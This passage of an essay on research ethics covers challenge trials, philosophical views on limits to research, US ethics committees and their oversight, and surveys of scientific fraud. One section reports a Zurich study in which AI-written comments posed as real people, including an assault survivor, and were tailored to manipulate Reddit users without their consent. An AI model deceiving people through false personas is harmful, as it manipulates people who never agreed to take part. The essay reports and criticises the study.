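The London trial doesn't show that the risk was negligible. If 18 infected people all avoid serious illness, the true risk could still be as high as about 15%. The main evidence for a much lower risk came from millions of infected young people outside the trial. The trial also came too late to help produce the first vaccines. Caution caused some of the delay, but researchers also had to manufacture the virus and find a safe dose, which critics had predicted in 2020 could take one to two years.

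The clearest loss of knowledge came from a limit both sides accepted. Infecting 80-year-olds would have provided the most useful information, but nobody seriously proposed it.

### Limits that hold and limits that bend

People who agree that ethics limits research can still disagree about whether a limit may be broken to do a great deal of good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished goals from side constraints. If not violating people's rights is a goal, I may violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations, but if it is a side constraint, I may not, whatever the violation would achieve.

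Let K be the good that a study's knowledge would do and V the seriousness of the wrongs the study involves. Someone who weighs wrongs against benefits picks the study with the largest K − wV, where w is the weight she gives to wrongs. Someone who accepts side constraints first discards every study in which V is above zero, then picks the one with the largest K from the rest.

Suppose that forcibly infecting 100 prisoners would bring a vaccine forward by a month and save 8,000 lives, and that each prisoner had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. The expected number of deaths among the prisoners is 0.1. Someone who weighs harms against benefits can still refuse, but only by giving harm to the prisoners a very high weight, w, and she must agree if enough lives would be saved. Someone who treats the rule against forced infection as a side constraint refuses no matter how many lives it would save. Nozick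 left open whether such constraints hold when the alternative is a moral catastrophe.

International law treats consent as a side constraint. The 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids medical or scientific experiments on anyone without free consent. Solbakk and colleagues report that the drafters rejected an exception for "the interest of community health", and that states may not suspend the rule even in a public emergency. But ethics committees weigh most other things, comparing a study's risks with its expected benefits and accepting a higher risk for a more important question. Both kinds of limit protected the London volunteers. Nobody could infect them without their consent, and nobody would have approved the trial if the risk had been much greater.

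Side constraints will sometimes prevent us from learning things. If a rule forbade only useless studies, nobody would have a good reason to break it, so it would never need to be absolute.

### Is medical progress optional?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that this loss of knowledge was bearable. In his 1969 essay "Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects", he called progress "an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment". He thought that a society can survive conquering cancer or heart disease more slowly, sad as that is for the people who die in the meantime, but can't survive losing the moral values that overly ruthless research would destroy. He objected to experiments on people less because they are dangerous than because they turn a person into a thing, a mere specimen. He thought that only real consent, from people who understand the research and share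 its purpose, can put this right. So he wanted researchers to volunteer first, then the best-informed members of the public, and the sick, the poor and the captive last, which is the reverse of what happened at Willowbrook.

Jonas distinguished improving a tolerable situation from averting a disaster. He allowed that a sudden emergency, such as an epidemic, could justify measures that ordinary progress couldn't. His argument is therefore weaker against COVID-19 challenge trials than it may seem, particularly because the volunteers were educated adults who wanted to help.

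The bioethicist John Harris took the opposite view in "Scientific research is a moral duty" (2005). He argued that we ought to prevent serious harm when we reasonably can, and that medical research prevents serious harm. He also argued that because we benefit from studies other people took part in, it is unfair to refuse to take part ourselves. He compared taking part to jury service, which societies require because everyone needs juries.

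Harris's first argument is a good reply to the word "optional". People dying of a common disease aren't in a tolerable situation, and it isn't obvious why a slow disaster should count for less than a sudden one. His argument from fairness is weaker. Many patients have paid for their medicines, and past volunteers mostly helped without asking for anything in return. Even if I have a duty to join a study, it doesn't follow that someone else may put me in it without asking. Jonas's constraint still holds if research is one duty among others and doesn't override consent.

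### "Get out of the way"

In 2015 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued much more bluntly for faster research in *The moral imperative for bioethics*. New gene-editing methods had led some scientists and ethicists to call for a pause. Pinker noted that humanity had lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to disease and disability in 2010, about a third of the potential total, and that delaying an effective treatment by even a year could mean death or suffering for millions. He told bioethicists to "get out of the way". He objected to red tape and moratoria based on vague principles such as "dignity", and to panic about distant harms that nobody can predict. He accepted that research must protect individuals from identifiable harm, but thought the existing safeguards were ample.

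Daniel Sokol, a bioethicist and lawyer who has sat on several ethics committees, replied that researchers are poor judges of their own projects, since nearly everyone would sincerely but wrongly call their own work exemplary. Alice Dreger, a bioethicist who supported Pinker's main argument, told Nature News (*Bioethics accused of doing more harm than good*, 2015) that the safeguards don't work well in practice. Pinker answered that some fields protect people too little while others have too much bureaucracy, and that one failure to protect people doesn't justify more paperwork everywhere.

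In The Conversation's *Bioethics is a moral imperative*, the philosopher Matthew Beard argued that counting the lives lost to delay settles the question only for a utilitarian, who thinks the right action is whichever does the most good. He also fairly pointed out that Pinker called technological prediction futile while forecasting vast benefits from research. Beard's first point is true of the consent rule, but Pinker wasn't asking anyone to drop consent, though Beard wrote as if Pinker wanted to remove all oversight. Hardly anybody thinks a six-month wait for paperwork is a moral requirement that holds regardless of the benefits of skipping it, so even people who reject utilitarianism have reason to ask what good the wait does.

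Julian Savulescu, an Oxford bioethicist who largely agreed with Pinker, thought committees were often looking at the wrong things. He blamed the 2001 death of Ellen Roche, a healthy volunteer in an asthma study, on researchers who had not searched the existing literature systematically. He had argued some years earlier that committees should insist on such reviews. In that case, stricter ethical review would also have improved the science. Holly Fernandez Lynch (2015), in *Pinker on the moral imperative for bioethics*, suggested changing the default so that people would welcome new science unless there was strong reason to worry.

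### Counting the lives lost to delay

Savulescu illustrated the harm of delaying research with an imaginary disease that kills 100,000 people a year, so each year's delay to a cure means 100,000 more deaths. Most real estimates are calculated the same way, by multiplying the length of the delay by the number of lives the treatment saves each year.

The best-known estimates concern drug approval. In 1985 Dale Gieringer compared when the United States and other countries approved important drugs. He estimated that American delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths per decade, while stricter American rules prevented perhaps 5,000 to 10,000. Tomas Philipson and colleagues later studied a 1992 law that charged companies fees to fund faster FDA reviews. They estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs caused the loss of at most 56,000.

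These figures depend heavily on which drugs one counts. One American pharmacologist estimated that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Its manufacturer later withdrew it from general use because it damaged patients' eyes and abdomens. The estimates also measure deaths rather than lost knowledge. A regulator who asks for another trial is asking for more evidence, so slow approval may lead to deaths while adding to what we know. Fialuridine would have killed far more people if doctors had started prescribing it after the early trials.

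Rules about consent can slow research, and patients can die because of the delay. The ISIS-2 trial tested aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug in 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks. Within five weeks, 13.2% of the patients who received neither drug had died of heart or circulatory causes, compared with 8.0% of those who received both. A six-month delay to that result would lead to about 2,600 more deaths in a country where 100,000 such patients a year went untreated. The organisers complained that detailed American consent procedures had slowed recruitment, and critics of ethics review estimate that thousands of people died as a result. These estimates are right only if doctors would have changed their practice as soon as they saw the results, which they often don't.

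Donald Berry and colleagues simulated several kinds of COVID-19 vaccine trial under 756 combinations of assumptions. Under the best conditions, a challenge trial would have prevented 1.1 million more infections and 8,000 more deaths in the United States than the next best design. But that advantage depended on researchers setting it up quickly or the virus spreading slowly. In most other cases, an adaptive trial, which changes as results come in, did better.

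Savulescu's illustration also leaves out the chance of failure. If a project has a 1 in 50 chance of leading to the cure, delaying it for a year leads to 2,000 more deaths on average, not 100,000. That is still a great many, and a strong argument against pointless delay. But critics of ethics review have to show how much of the delay is pointless, and they can't do that by multiplying deaths by years.

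### What each view has to give up

Moral rules limit what researchers can learn when the research requires something from the people the rules protect. Researchers can't learn much from stroke patients if nobody may use their records, and old people's reactions to a first infection remain uncertain if nobody may infect them. We lose much less knowledge when there is another way to get it, as there was for the German air force.

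A defender of the integration view therefore can't say that unethical research is always defective as science. But even if cruel studies sometimes produce true results, she can still claim that moral judgement affects how much evidence a scientist demands and that honesty is necessary for knowledge.

The constraint view explains these conflicts more naturally, since it treats the pursuit of knowledge and the protection of people as separate aims. But its defenders should admit that the limits prevent us from learning some things, and say which limits are absolute and which they would relax for a large enough benefit. The ECMO trials are also difficult for this view. Doctors had to decide when the deaths in one group were enough to show that the other treatment was better, and each additional baby they randomised made the answer more certain but was put at risk. A defender can hand the decision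 to an outside committee with a stopping rule fixed in advance, but whoever writes that rule still has to decide how much certainty would justify a baby's death.

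## What do ethics committees do, and do they work?

In most countries, doctors who want to run a trial like the ECMO ones must first get an ethics committee's approval. Governments began to require this only after they saw how little codes and good intentions protected people.

### From Nuremberg to Belmont

In August 1947 an American military court at Nuremberg convicted sixteen people in a trial over Nazi medical crimes. Its judgment set out ten conditions for experiments on human beings, now called the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the person's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". The judges placed the duty to obtain it on whoever starts, directs or carries out the experiment, and did not mention committees. American doctors paid the code little attention. Jay Katz, a psychiatrist who taught law at Yale, later said they saw it as a good code for barbarians but unnecessary for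 ordinary physicians.

From 1966 the US Public Health Service required committees to review the research it funded at universities. Meanwhile its own doctors continued to study men with untreated syphilis at Tuskegee. Penicillin had become the standard treatment by 1943, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, but the doctors did not offer it to the men. In 1969 a government panel considered whether to end the study. Nearly all its members were doctors, and only one argued for treating the men. The study stopped in 1972, after Peter Buxtun, a former employee of the Service, gave the story to the Associated Press.

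Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. Any institution that applied for federal health money to do research on people had to set up an institutional review board. The Act also created a commission to work out the principles behind the rules. Two of its eleven members had trained in theological ethics, and the commission asked many philosophers for essays. According to the National Academies' *Systematic Approaches To Bioethics*, nothing did more than the commission to stimulate bioethics as an academic field.

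The commission's Belmont Report (1979) named three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits, and justice requires them to choose participants fairly. The Tuskegee study had violated all three. Its doctors had deceived the men, left them untreated, and recruited poor Black farmers for research on a disease that can affect anyone.

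In 1991 US agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of regulations based on these principles. The health department (HHS) and 19 other departments and agencies follow it. The FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a doctor at an American university hospital has federal money for the small trial described earlier, which would randomly assign 200 patients to a new treatment or the usual care. She sends the committee her consent form, any advertisements for volunteers, and her protocol, which sets out the question, the methods and the known risks.

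Somebody other than the doctor first decides how closely the committee must look at the study. The rules recognise three main levels:

| Level | Typical study | Who reviews it | Repeat review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | Anonymous survey | Nobody, once an official confirms the exemption | None |
| Expedited | Listed procedures with minimal risk, such as drawing a little blood | One experienced member | Usually none, but yearly if the FDA regulates the study |
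| Full board | More than minimal risk, such as most drug trials | A majority of members, including a non-scientist | At least once a year |

Minimal risk means no more risk than people face in daily life or in a routine medical examination. A trial in which a fifth of the patients may die needs review by the full board. The board must have at least five members from varied backgrounds, including one with no connection to the hospital. Members may not review a study in which they have a conflict of interest.

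The criteria for approval appear in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). The board must find that:

- the study minimises risks, partly by using a sound research design;
- the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the expected knowledge;
- the researchers select participants fairly;
- they will seek informed consent and document it;
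- they will monitor the data for safety where appropriate;
- they will protect privacy and confidentiality.

The board must also add safeguards for people who are vulnerable to pressure, such as children and prisoners.

Our doctor should have trouble meeting the first criterion, because her trial has only about a 15% chance of detecting the benefit she hopes for. A board with a statistician might tell her to join a larger trial instead, but other boards might miss the problem and spend the meeting on the wording of the consent form.

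The board can approve the study, require changes or refuse it. Hospital managers can block a study that the board has approved, but they can't overrule a refusal. Once the trial starts, the doctor needs the board's permission to change the protocol, unless she has to act at once to protect a patient. She must also report unexpected problems, and the board can suspend or end the trial. In a trial like this one, a separate data monitoring committee, not the board, usually watches the death rates as they accumulate and recommends when to stop.

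If something serious goes wrong, the hospital reports it to the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule for research that HHS supports. According to a spring 2026 HHS newsletter, the office then judges whether the hospital's remedy is adequate. Often it must first write back for basic information, such as whether the committee or the sponsor paused the study.

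### Why this is the constraint view in practice

This system largely fits the constraint view. The decisive review comes before the work starts and concerns what researchers do to participants, leaving researchers free to interpret their data as they like. According to East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval*, which reproduces the regulation, the board also "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained", such as effects on public policy.

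There are good reasons for this limit. Without it, a board that feared cuts to a welfare programme could stop an economist from studying whether the programme keeps people out of work. Five or ten volunteers at a university are also badly placed to predict what a government will do with a result.

But the rule is lopsided. The board must count the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit, which usually means asking what good people could do with it, but it may not count the harm they could do with it. If a psychologist wants to learn how to change people's political opinions with short messages, the board can count the method's possible use in health campaigns as a benefit but can't count its possible use by propagandists as a risk.

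Under the design criterion, outsiders must also judge the science, but only to decide whether it justifies the risk. Someone who sees ethics as a limit on science can accept this.

Many things fall outside the committee's remit altogether:

- **Much private research.** The federal rules don't cover a study that has no federal support and doesn't involve an FDA-regulated product. GAO gives the example of a new surgical technique that a private organisation pays to test. Companies can also run experiments on their customers. Many universities, however, apply the rules voluntarily to all their research, and some US states go further than federal law.
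- **Work that doesn't count as research.** Doctors can try unproven treatments on individual patients as part of their care, which is how the Stockholm hospital classed Macchiarini's operations. Since the latest revision of the Common Rule, oral history doesn't count either.
- **Harm to third parties.** The rule protects the living people whom researchers study. It says little about a volunteer's flatmates, who may catch the virus he carries home from a vaccine trial, or about a small community that a study makes look bad.
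- **Most questions of use.** A project to design a weapon needs no approval from such a committee unless it involves human subjects. Some funders now ask about social effects before they award grants, but that is a separate process.

### Same study, different verdicts

Researchers have found it much easier to show that committees disagree than to show whether they protect anyone. In 2006, Lee Green and colleagues reported submitting one observational study of primary care to committees at 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. One committee exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required review by the full board, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, and the process used about 4,680 hours of staff time.

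In Britain, Emma Angell and colleagues had three committees independently review each of 18 applications. The committees disagreed on seven of them. Eighteen applications are too few for a precise estimate, but an application's chance of approval clearly depended partly on which committee reviewed it.

Sarah Edwards, Richard Ashcroft and Simon Kirchin argued in 2004 that ethics committees may reasonably disagree, because there is no single correct way to weigh a study's risks and benefits. That is plausible for a borderline trial, but it doesn't explain how one committee can exempt an observational study from review while another rejects the same study as too dangerous.

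Ethics committees sometimes approve studies they should reject. In 2009 investigators from the US Government Accountability Office invented a medical device and sent a protocol for testing it to three independent boards, which review studies for a fee and aren't part of a research institution. One of the three approved it. The investigators also registered a fictitious board with the Office for Human Research Protections. Federal officials said they didn't check whether registrations were accurate and lacked the staff to do so.

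The American authorities have since dealt with inconsistency partly by having fewer boards review each study. Since 2020 most federally supported studies that involve several US institutions have had to use a single board. This prevents 43 committees from reaching different verdicts, but if the one board misses a danger, no other board will catch it. Independent boards have gained work from the move to single review. GAO found that they reviewed 25% of research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021.

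Committees and regulators can also disagree about what counts as a risk. Between 2004 and 2009, doctors at 22 American sites ran a trial called SUPPORT to find out how much oxygen to give premature babies, since too much can damage their eyes and too little can kill them. They randomly assigned about 1,300 babies to the lower or higher part of the range that guidelines already allowed. Severe eye disease affected 8.6% of survivors in the lower group and 17.9% in the higher group, but 19.9% of the lower group died, compared with 16.2% of the higher group.

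In 2013 OHRP concluded that the consent form approved at the lead site, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, failed to describe foreseeable risks, including death. Defenders of the trial replied that every baby had received oxygen within the accepted range. But the trial changed how much oxygen many babies received, and their parents would probably have wanted to know that the doctors were comparing death rates. OHRP suspended enforcement while it wrote guidance on the question, and ten years later it still hadn't finished.

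### How often anyone checks the committees

GAO counted about 2,300 review boards in the United States, run by some 1,800 organisations. The FDA inspected an average of 133 a year between 2010 and 2021. OHRP completed 88 inspections in those twelve years, or about seven a year. At that rate, OHRP would need roughly 230 years to visit each of the 1,600 or so organisations whose boards review research for HHS.

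The FDA found violations serious enough for official action in 4% of its inspections, while OHRP found that the board had broken the rules in 52% of its routine inspections. The gap may be due to OHRP's methods rather than worse boards. OHRP does fewer but more thorough inspections, in which its inspectors sit in on a meeting and read more protocols. Many of the failures the FDA found involved missing minutes or written procedures, which are weak evidence of whether anyone came to harm.

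Inspectors sometimes find problems more serious than bad paperwork. In 2021 OHRP learned that a participant had died by suicide in a trial for depression and reduced mobility at the New York State Psychiatric Institute. Its investigation widened from that study to how the institute's board reviewed research in general. According to a news story republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, the office put all the institute's HHS-funded clinical research on hold. The case can be read as a failure of the board or as a success for outside oversight of it, though one that came only after a death.

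In May 2024 the FDA finished a review of its own inspections. It found that independent ethics boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it inspected. Inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times what the agency's resources allow. It now plans to inspect the independent boards at least once every five years and to set no fixed timetable for the others.

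### Harm that didn't happen

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady published a systematic review of 43 empirical studies of American ethics boards. The studies described who sat on the boards, how long they took and how much they varied, but none measured how well they protected participants. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the Office for Human Research Protections and the Food and Drug Administration had not assessed this either, and that nobody had a validated way of doing so.

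It is hard to tell how well ethics committees work, partly because a prevented injury leaves no record. If a committee makes a doctor lower the dose and nobody falls ill, she can't tell whether anyone would have at the higher dose. Researchers may also drop dangerous ideas because they expect a refusal, so some of a committee's greatest benefit may come from studies it never reviews. Sponsors, doctors and data monitors also protect participants, so a low injury rate may have little to do with the committee.

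To test whether ethics committees work, researchers could randomly assign some studies to committee review and let others go ahead without it, but the experiment would have to be very large. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues reported in 2015 that 34 serious adverse events occurred among 11,028 healthy volunteers in 394 early drug trials run by Pfizer, a rate of 0.31%. If the rate without review were twice as high, the experiment would need about 7,500 volunteers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, by the formula used earlier for the number of patients in a trial. At an average of 28 volunteers per trial, about 270 drug trials would have to run without ethical review, which no government would allow.

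Researchers could still learn a good deal from smaller studies:

- They could send boards mock protocols with planted faults, as GAO's investigators did, and count how many each board finds.
- They could give experts the first and final versions of real protocols, without saying which is which, and ask them which is safer for participants. This would show what review changes, though not how many injuries it prevents.
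- They could test whether participants understand the consent forms that boards have revised better than the originals. Understanding is common enough to measure with a few hundred people.
- For low-risk research, where a mistake would do little damage, they could randomly assign studies to full or lighter review and compare complaints, delays and breaches of privacy.

The government also considered collecting reports of adverse events in a central database when it revised the Common Rule. It dropped the plan after many commenters doubted that figures from such different studies would mean much. Their doubt was reasonable, because a board that reviews cancer trials will see more deaths than one that reviews surveys, no matter how well it does its job.

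After GAO's report, OHRP asked its advisory committee, SACHRP, how to measure effectiveness. In October 2023 the committee recommended using existing standards and inspections and developing new tools, and it stressed that the research would need grants (SACHRP, 2023). In October 2024 OHRP and the FDA held a public meeting on four possible approaches. GAO then closed its recommendation as "implemented", while noting that HHS had adopted no new approach. Consulting was enough because GAO had asked the agencies to consult people and to act "as appropriate". As of December 2025 the question that Abbott and Grady raised was still open.

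### Bots on a debating forum

A committee can also give good advice but have no power to enforce it. On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments there to see whether AI could change people's minds. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the bots posed as people including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

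The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had seen the plan beforehand and considered the study "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, it advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI comments, so complying with the rules would have meant changing the experiment completely or abandoning it. But a university spokesperson told Ho (2025), a Washington Post reporter, that the committee's assessments were only recommendations and that the researchers were responsible for the project. Swiss law gives ethics committees binding power over research on disease and the human body, which does not include a study of online argument.

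The researchers did not tell the users about the study until it was over. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched during the study to arguments tailored to each user's likely age, sex and politics, without consulting the ethics committee again. iAfrica reports that the instructions to the AI model falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

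In a draft, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. They added that users had never suspected the comments were AI-written, and warned that networks of bots could easily enter online communities. The moderators complained to the university and told the forum about the study in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal. Reddit announced formal legal demands against the researchers, and the university promised a stricter review process, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). By 30 April the researchers had withdrawn the study.

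The researchers argued that they couldn't have announced the bots without ruining the experiment. That is probably true of this design, but other designs were possible. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts to test how persuasive its models were, without experimenting on the forum's users. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that people who take part in a study are doing others a service, so researchers must tell them about the risks even when these are low. On that view, the researchers wronged the users even if nobody was hurt.

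An American board might not have stopped the experiment. The Common Rule lets a board waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver wouldn't harm participants' rights or welfare. The board would have had to disregard the danger that propagandists might copy the method. But if the board had made the same recommendations conditions of approval, the researchers couldn't have gone ahead without meeting them.

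### Reform the committees or abolish them?

The historian Zachary Schrag argues in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that the American rules never suited much of the research they came to cover. The people who wrote them had medical and psychological experiments in mind and hardly consulted anthropologists, historians or sociologists. An anthropologist can't submit questions in advance for conversations that will develop over a year. The principles can also be wrong for the work. A doctor should try not to harm her patients, but a political scientist who interviews a corrupt mayor may have good reason to publish something that harms him. Schrag thinks regulators never showed that such research was dangerous enough to need prior approval.

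Defenders of review can cite the sociologist Laud Humphreys. In the 1960s he watched men have sex in public toilets, used their car registration numbers to trace their addresses, and later interviewed some of them at home under a false pretext. If his notes had leaked, the men could have lost their jobs and families or gone to prison. His study is a good reason to review covert research, but not to review every interview. Regulators partly accepted this when they excluded oral history from the Common Rule.

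Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants to abolish the boards. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015) he argues that research is much safer than its regulators assume, and that people die because boards delay and distort it. He also thinks the boards lack what we expect of anyone with power over others, such as clear rules, published reasons and a right of appeal. In his view, ordinary law and professional discipline could deal with researchers who do harm.

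Critics of ethics committees often cite a project in Michigan hospitals, where doctors adopted a short checklist for inserting tubes into large veins. Within 18 months, infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of use. In 2007 the US Office for Human Research Protections decided that the project counted as research on human subjects and had needed full review and consent. It relented early the next year, after an outcry. The checklist had added no risk for patients, so the ruling seems to have protected no one.

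Schneider's argument is strongest for studies like that one. When researchers only read records or ask anonymous questions, there is little harm to prevent, so even a perfect board can do very little good. The argument is weaker for experimental drugs. People can sue after an injury, but a lawsuit can't undo a death. Volunteers also depend on the researchers to tell them the dangers. For both reasons, we don't leave drug safety or aviation to the courts alone.

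The death of Jesse Gelsinger in 1999 shows the limits of both positions. He was 18 and had a mild form of a rare liver disease when he joined a gene-transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Several bodies had reviewed the trial. The FDA later found that the researchers had failed to report side effects in earlier volunteers promptly and had treated him although a blood test put him outside the trial's limits. Somebody also needed to check that the researchers kept to what they had promised, and relying on their professional conscience would have made such checks less likely.

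The complaint that boards hold power without giving reasons or allowing appeals is harder to answer, and few defenders try. Robert Klitzman, a psychiatrist who interviewed 46 board members, chairs and administrators for *The Ethics Police?* (2015), wants to make boards more open and consistent, not abolish them. If boards published their decisions, they could learn from one another, as courts do, and critics would have the evidence to show that a particular refusal was foolish.

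Schneider's comparison of injuries prevented with lives lost to delay also leaves out consent. No one has shown that the users of r/ChangeMyView were injured, but most people would still think the researchers should have asked them.

### American oversight since 2025

In 2025 the US government began to cut back its supervision of the boards. It cancelled the March meeting of SACHRP, the advisory committee that had met since 2003 and had studied how to measure the boards' effectiveness. In April the lawyers Bourque and Hesse (2025) reported that the government had apparently disbanded the committee. Steinbrook (2025) reported in *Outrage of the Month* that OHRP had shrunk to about ten people, compared with about 40 at full staffing.

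Molly Klote, the director of the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), lost her job in July. She favoured deregulation but wanted to test it first. Defino (2025), in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*, reports that Klote thought many recent changes to the rule, including the requirement of a single review board, were based on expert opinion rather than data. Agencies may waive parts of the Common Rule for an experiment, so she planned randomised trials of different ways of reviewing research. The Department of Veterans Affairs had verbally agreed to pay a coordinator for five years, but its officials hadn't signed the agreement when she left, and she doubted that the remaining staff could take on the project.

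OHRP still takes incident reports and runs training courses, but it told GAO in December 2025 that losing staff had slowed its work on choosing which boards to inspect.

The rules may change. HHS announced in its *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026*, part of a plan published in July 2026, that it was considering a simpler Common Rule with more exemptions for low-risk research and easier approval of trivial changes to a protocol. Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the administration, reports that officials also want to redefine "undue influence", meaning improper pressure or inducement that can make consent less than free. HHS hadn't published the proposed rule by 20 September.

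Schrag and Schneider would welcome many of the exemptions, and the case for exempting surveys and medical records is good. A change to "undue influence" is riskier because it affects prisoners, poor people and patients whose own doctors ask them to enrol. HHS could let some institutions adopt the new rules a year or two before others and compare what happens to their participants. If every university changed at once, with only ten people reading the incident reports, an increase in harm would be easy to miss.

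## How far can scientists be trusted to regulate themselves?

Ethics committees look mainly at what researchers plan to do to participants. They rarely check whether results are honest or whether an experiment could hurt people outside the study. Most countries rely largely on scientists to control themselves and one another on both matters. But scientists have much more reason to police dishonesty than dangerous experiments. When a scientist fakes data, other scientists are among the first to suffer, because they waste years building on the results. A scientist who makes a dangerous microbe gets credit for the work, while most of the victims will be people outside science.

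### The case for trust

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known argument for leaving scientists alone. He compared research to a group of helpers putting together a giant jigsaw puzzle. If each helper takes a share of the pieces home, few of the pieces will fit together. The helpers do best when they work in sight of one another, because each new piece shows the others what they can do next. A manager who directed every move would limit the group to what one person could think of.

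Polanyi also explained how such a group could keep out bad work. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge the fields next to their own. These areas overlap, so chains of competent judges connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. Polanyi thought the resulting authority was shared among scientists rather than held by anyone above them. Scientists use it when they referee papers, appoint professors and award grants.

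Polanyi thought outsiders could not steer research towards useful ends because nobody knows where it will lead. In January 1945 a BBC panel asked him and Bertrand Russell about the technical uses of relativity, and neither could think of any. The first atomic bomb exploded a few months later. Polanyi concluded that people can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but can't shape it.

This is a good argument against planning discoveries, but a weak one against outsiders forbidding experiments, which Polanyi admitted they can do. It also counts against trusting scientists to foresee danger, since two of Britain's leading thinkers couldn't predict the atomic bomb in the year it was first used.

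The Harvard anaesthetist Henry Beecher trusted the individual researcher, although he had collected evidence against doing so. In 1966 he described 22 American studies that he thought had endangered people, usually without proper consent. According to Harvard Magazine, researchers had injected live cancer cells into people who didn't know it, and infected mentally disabled children with hepatitis, as Krugman did at Willowbrook. David Rothman's history *Strangers at the Bedside* describes another study, in which doctors put catheters into 26 newborn babies and X-rayed them repeatedly to watch their bladders fill and empty. Beecher wrote that such procedures were "not uncommon" and came from leading medical schools and hospitals.

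Henry Beecher did not want committees to take over the regulation of research. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler explain in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* that he doubted whether anyone could obtain fully informed consent. He thought an intelligent, conscientious and compassionate investigator protected patients better than formal rules.

Beecher was right that a committee reads a plan, while the investigator is there when a patient's liver starts to fail. But the doctors in his 22 examples presumably thought they were responsible investigators, and he admitted in a 1965 lecture that people could have criticised his own laboratory's earlier work. His advice to rely on responsible investigators gives patients no way to identify them. His article did help patients, by embarrassing the profession and prompting the federal rules that he disliked.

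### What researchers admit

Surveys are the most direct evidence of how often scientists cheat. Fanelli (2009), in *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?*, combined surveys from about 1986 to 2005. On average, about 2% of scientists admitted that they had fabricated, falsified or altered data at least once, and about 14% said they knew of a colleague who had.

These figures are compatible. If 2% of scientists cheat, and each respondent knows seven or eight colleagues well enough to notice cheating, about 14% of respondents will know a cheat. But colleagues miss many cases, and several respondents may report the same one, so we can't infer from the 14% how common cheating is.

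Fanelli thought the 2% was too low, because scientists have strong reasons to hide fraud and hardly any to confess to fraud they didn't commit. In one group of biomedical trainees in San Diego, 4.9% said they had modified results, but 81% said they would cherry-pick, leave out or invent data to get funding or a publication. The wording of the question also affects the answers, since fewer people admit to "falsifying" data than to "altering" them.

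Researchers can reduce the fear of confessing with a method called randomised response. In a simple version, each person secretly tosses a coin, ticks "yes" if it lands heads, and answers honestly if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" is a confession, but researchers can still estimate how many are. If 540 out of 1,000 people tick "yes", about 500 did so because of the coin, so about 40 of the other 500, or 8%, were confessing. The method is less precise than a direct question, with a margin of error for 1,000 people of about 6 percentage points either way, compared with less than 2.

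In *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) used randomised response to survey academic researchers throughout the Netherlands. From 6,813 completed surveys, they estimated that 8.3% of researchers had fabricated or falsified something in the previous three years, with a range of 6.2% to 10.3%.

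This is about four times Fanelli's figure and covers a shorter period, but the methods and populations differ, so it doesn't show that fraud has quadrupled. At the institutions where Gopalakrishna and colleagues could calculate a response rate, it was about 21%. Cheats may have ignored the survey, or people upset about fraud may have been more willing to answer. If everyone who didn't respond were honest, the true rate of fraud would still be nearly 2%.

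Indirect questions have problems of their own. *Estimating the prevalence of researcher misconduct*, a British study of biologists, found that 1.1% admitted plagiarism when asked directly and 4.2% when they only had to say how many statements on a list applied to them. But the same method gave an impossible estimate, below zero, for taking other people's ideas. One survey in Fanelli's review tried randomised response on part of its sample and found no more misconduct than with direct questions.

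Researchers admit lesser faults much more readily. In the Dutch survey, 51.3% said they often engaged in at least one of eleven questionable practices, and 17.5% said they often left valid negative results unpublished. *The ‘shades of grey’ in research integrity*, a 2026 report of a survey of 1,573 researchers in Portugal, found that about 91% admitted at least one of twelve such practices. The most common included listing authors who had contributed too little and citing papers without reading them. Most of these researchers are not frauds, and probably few think they are doing much harm.

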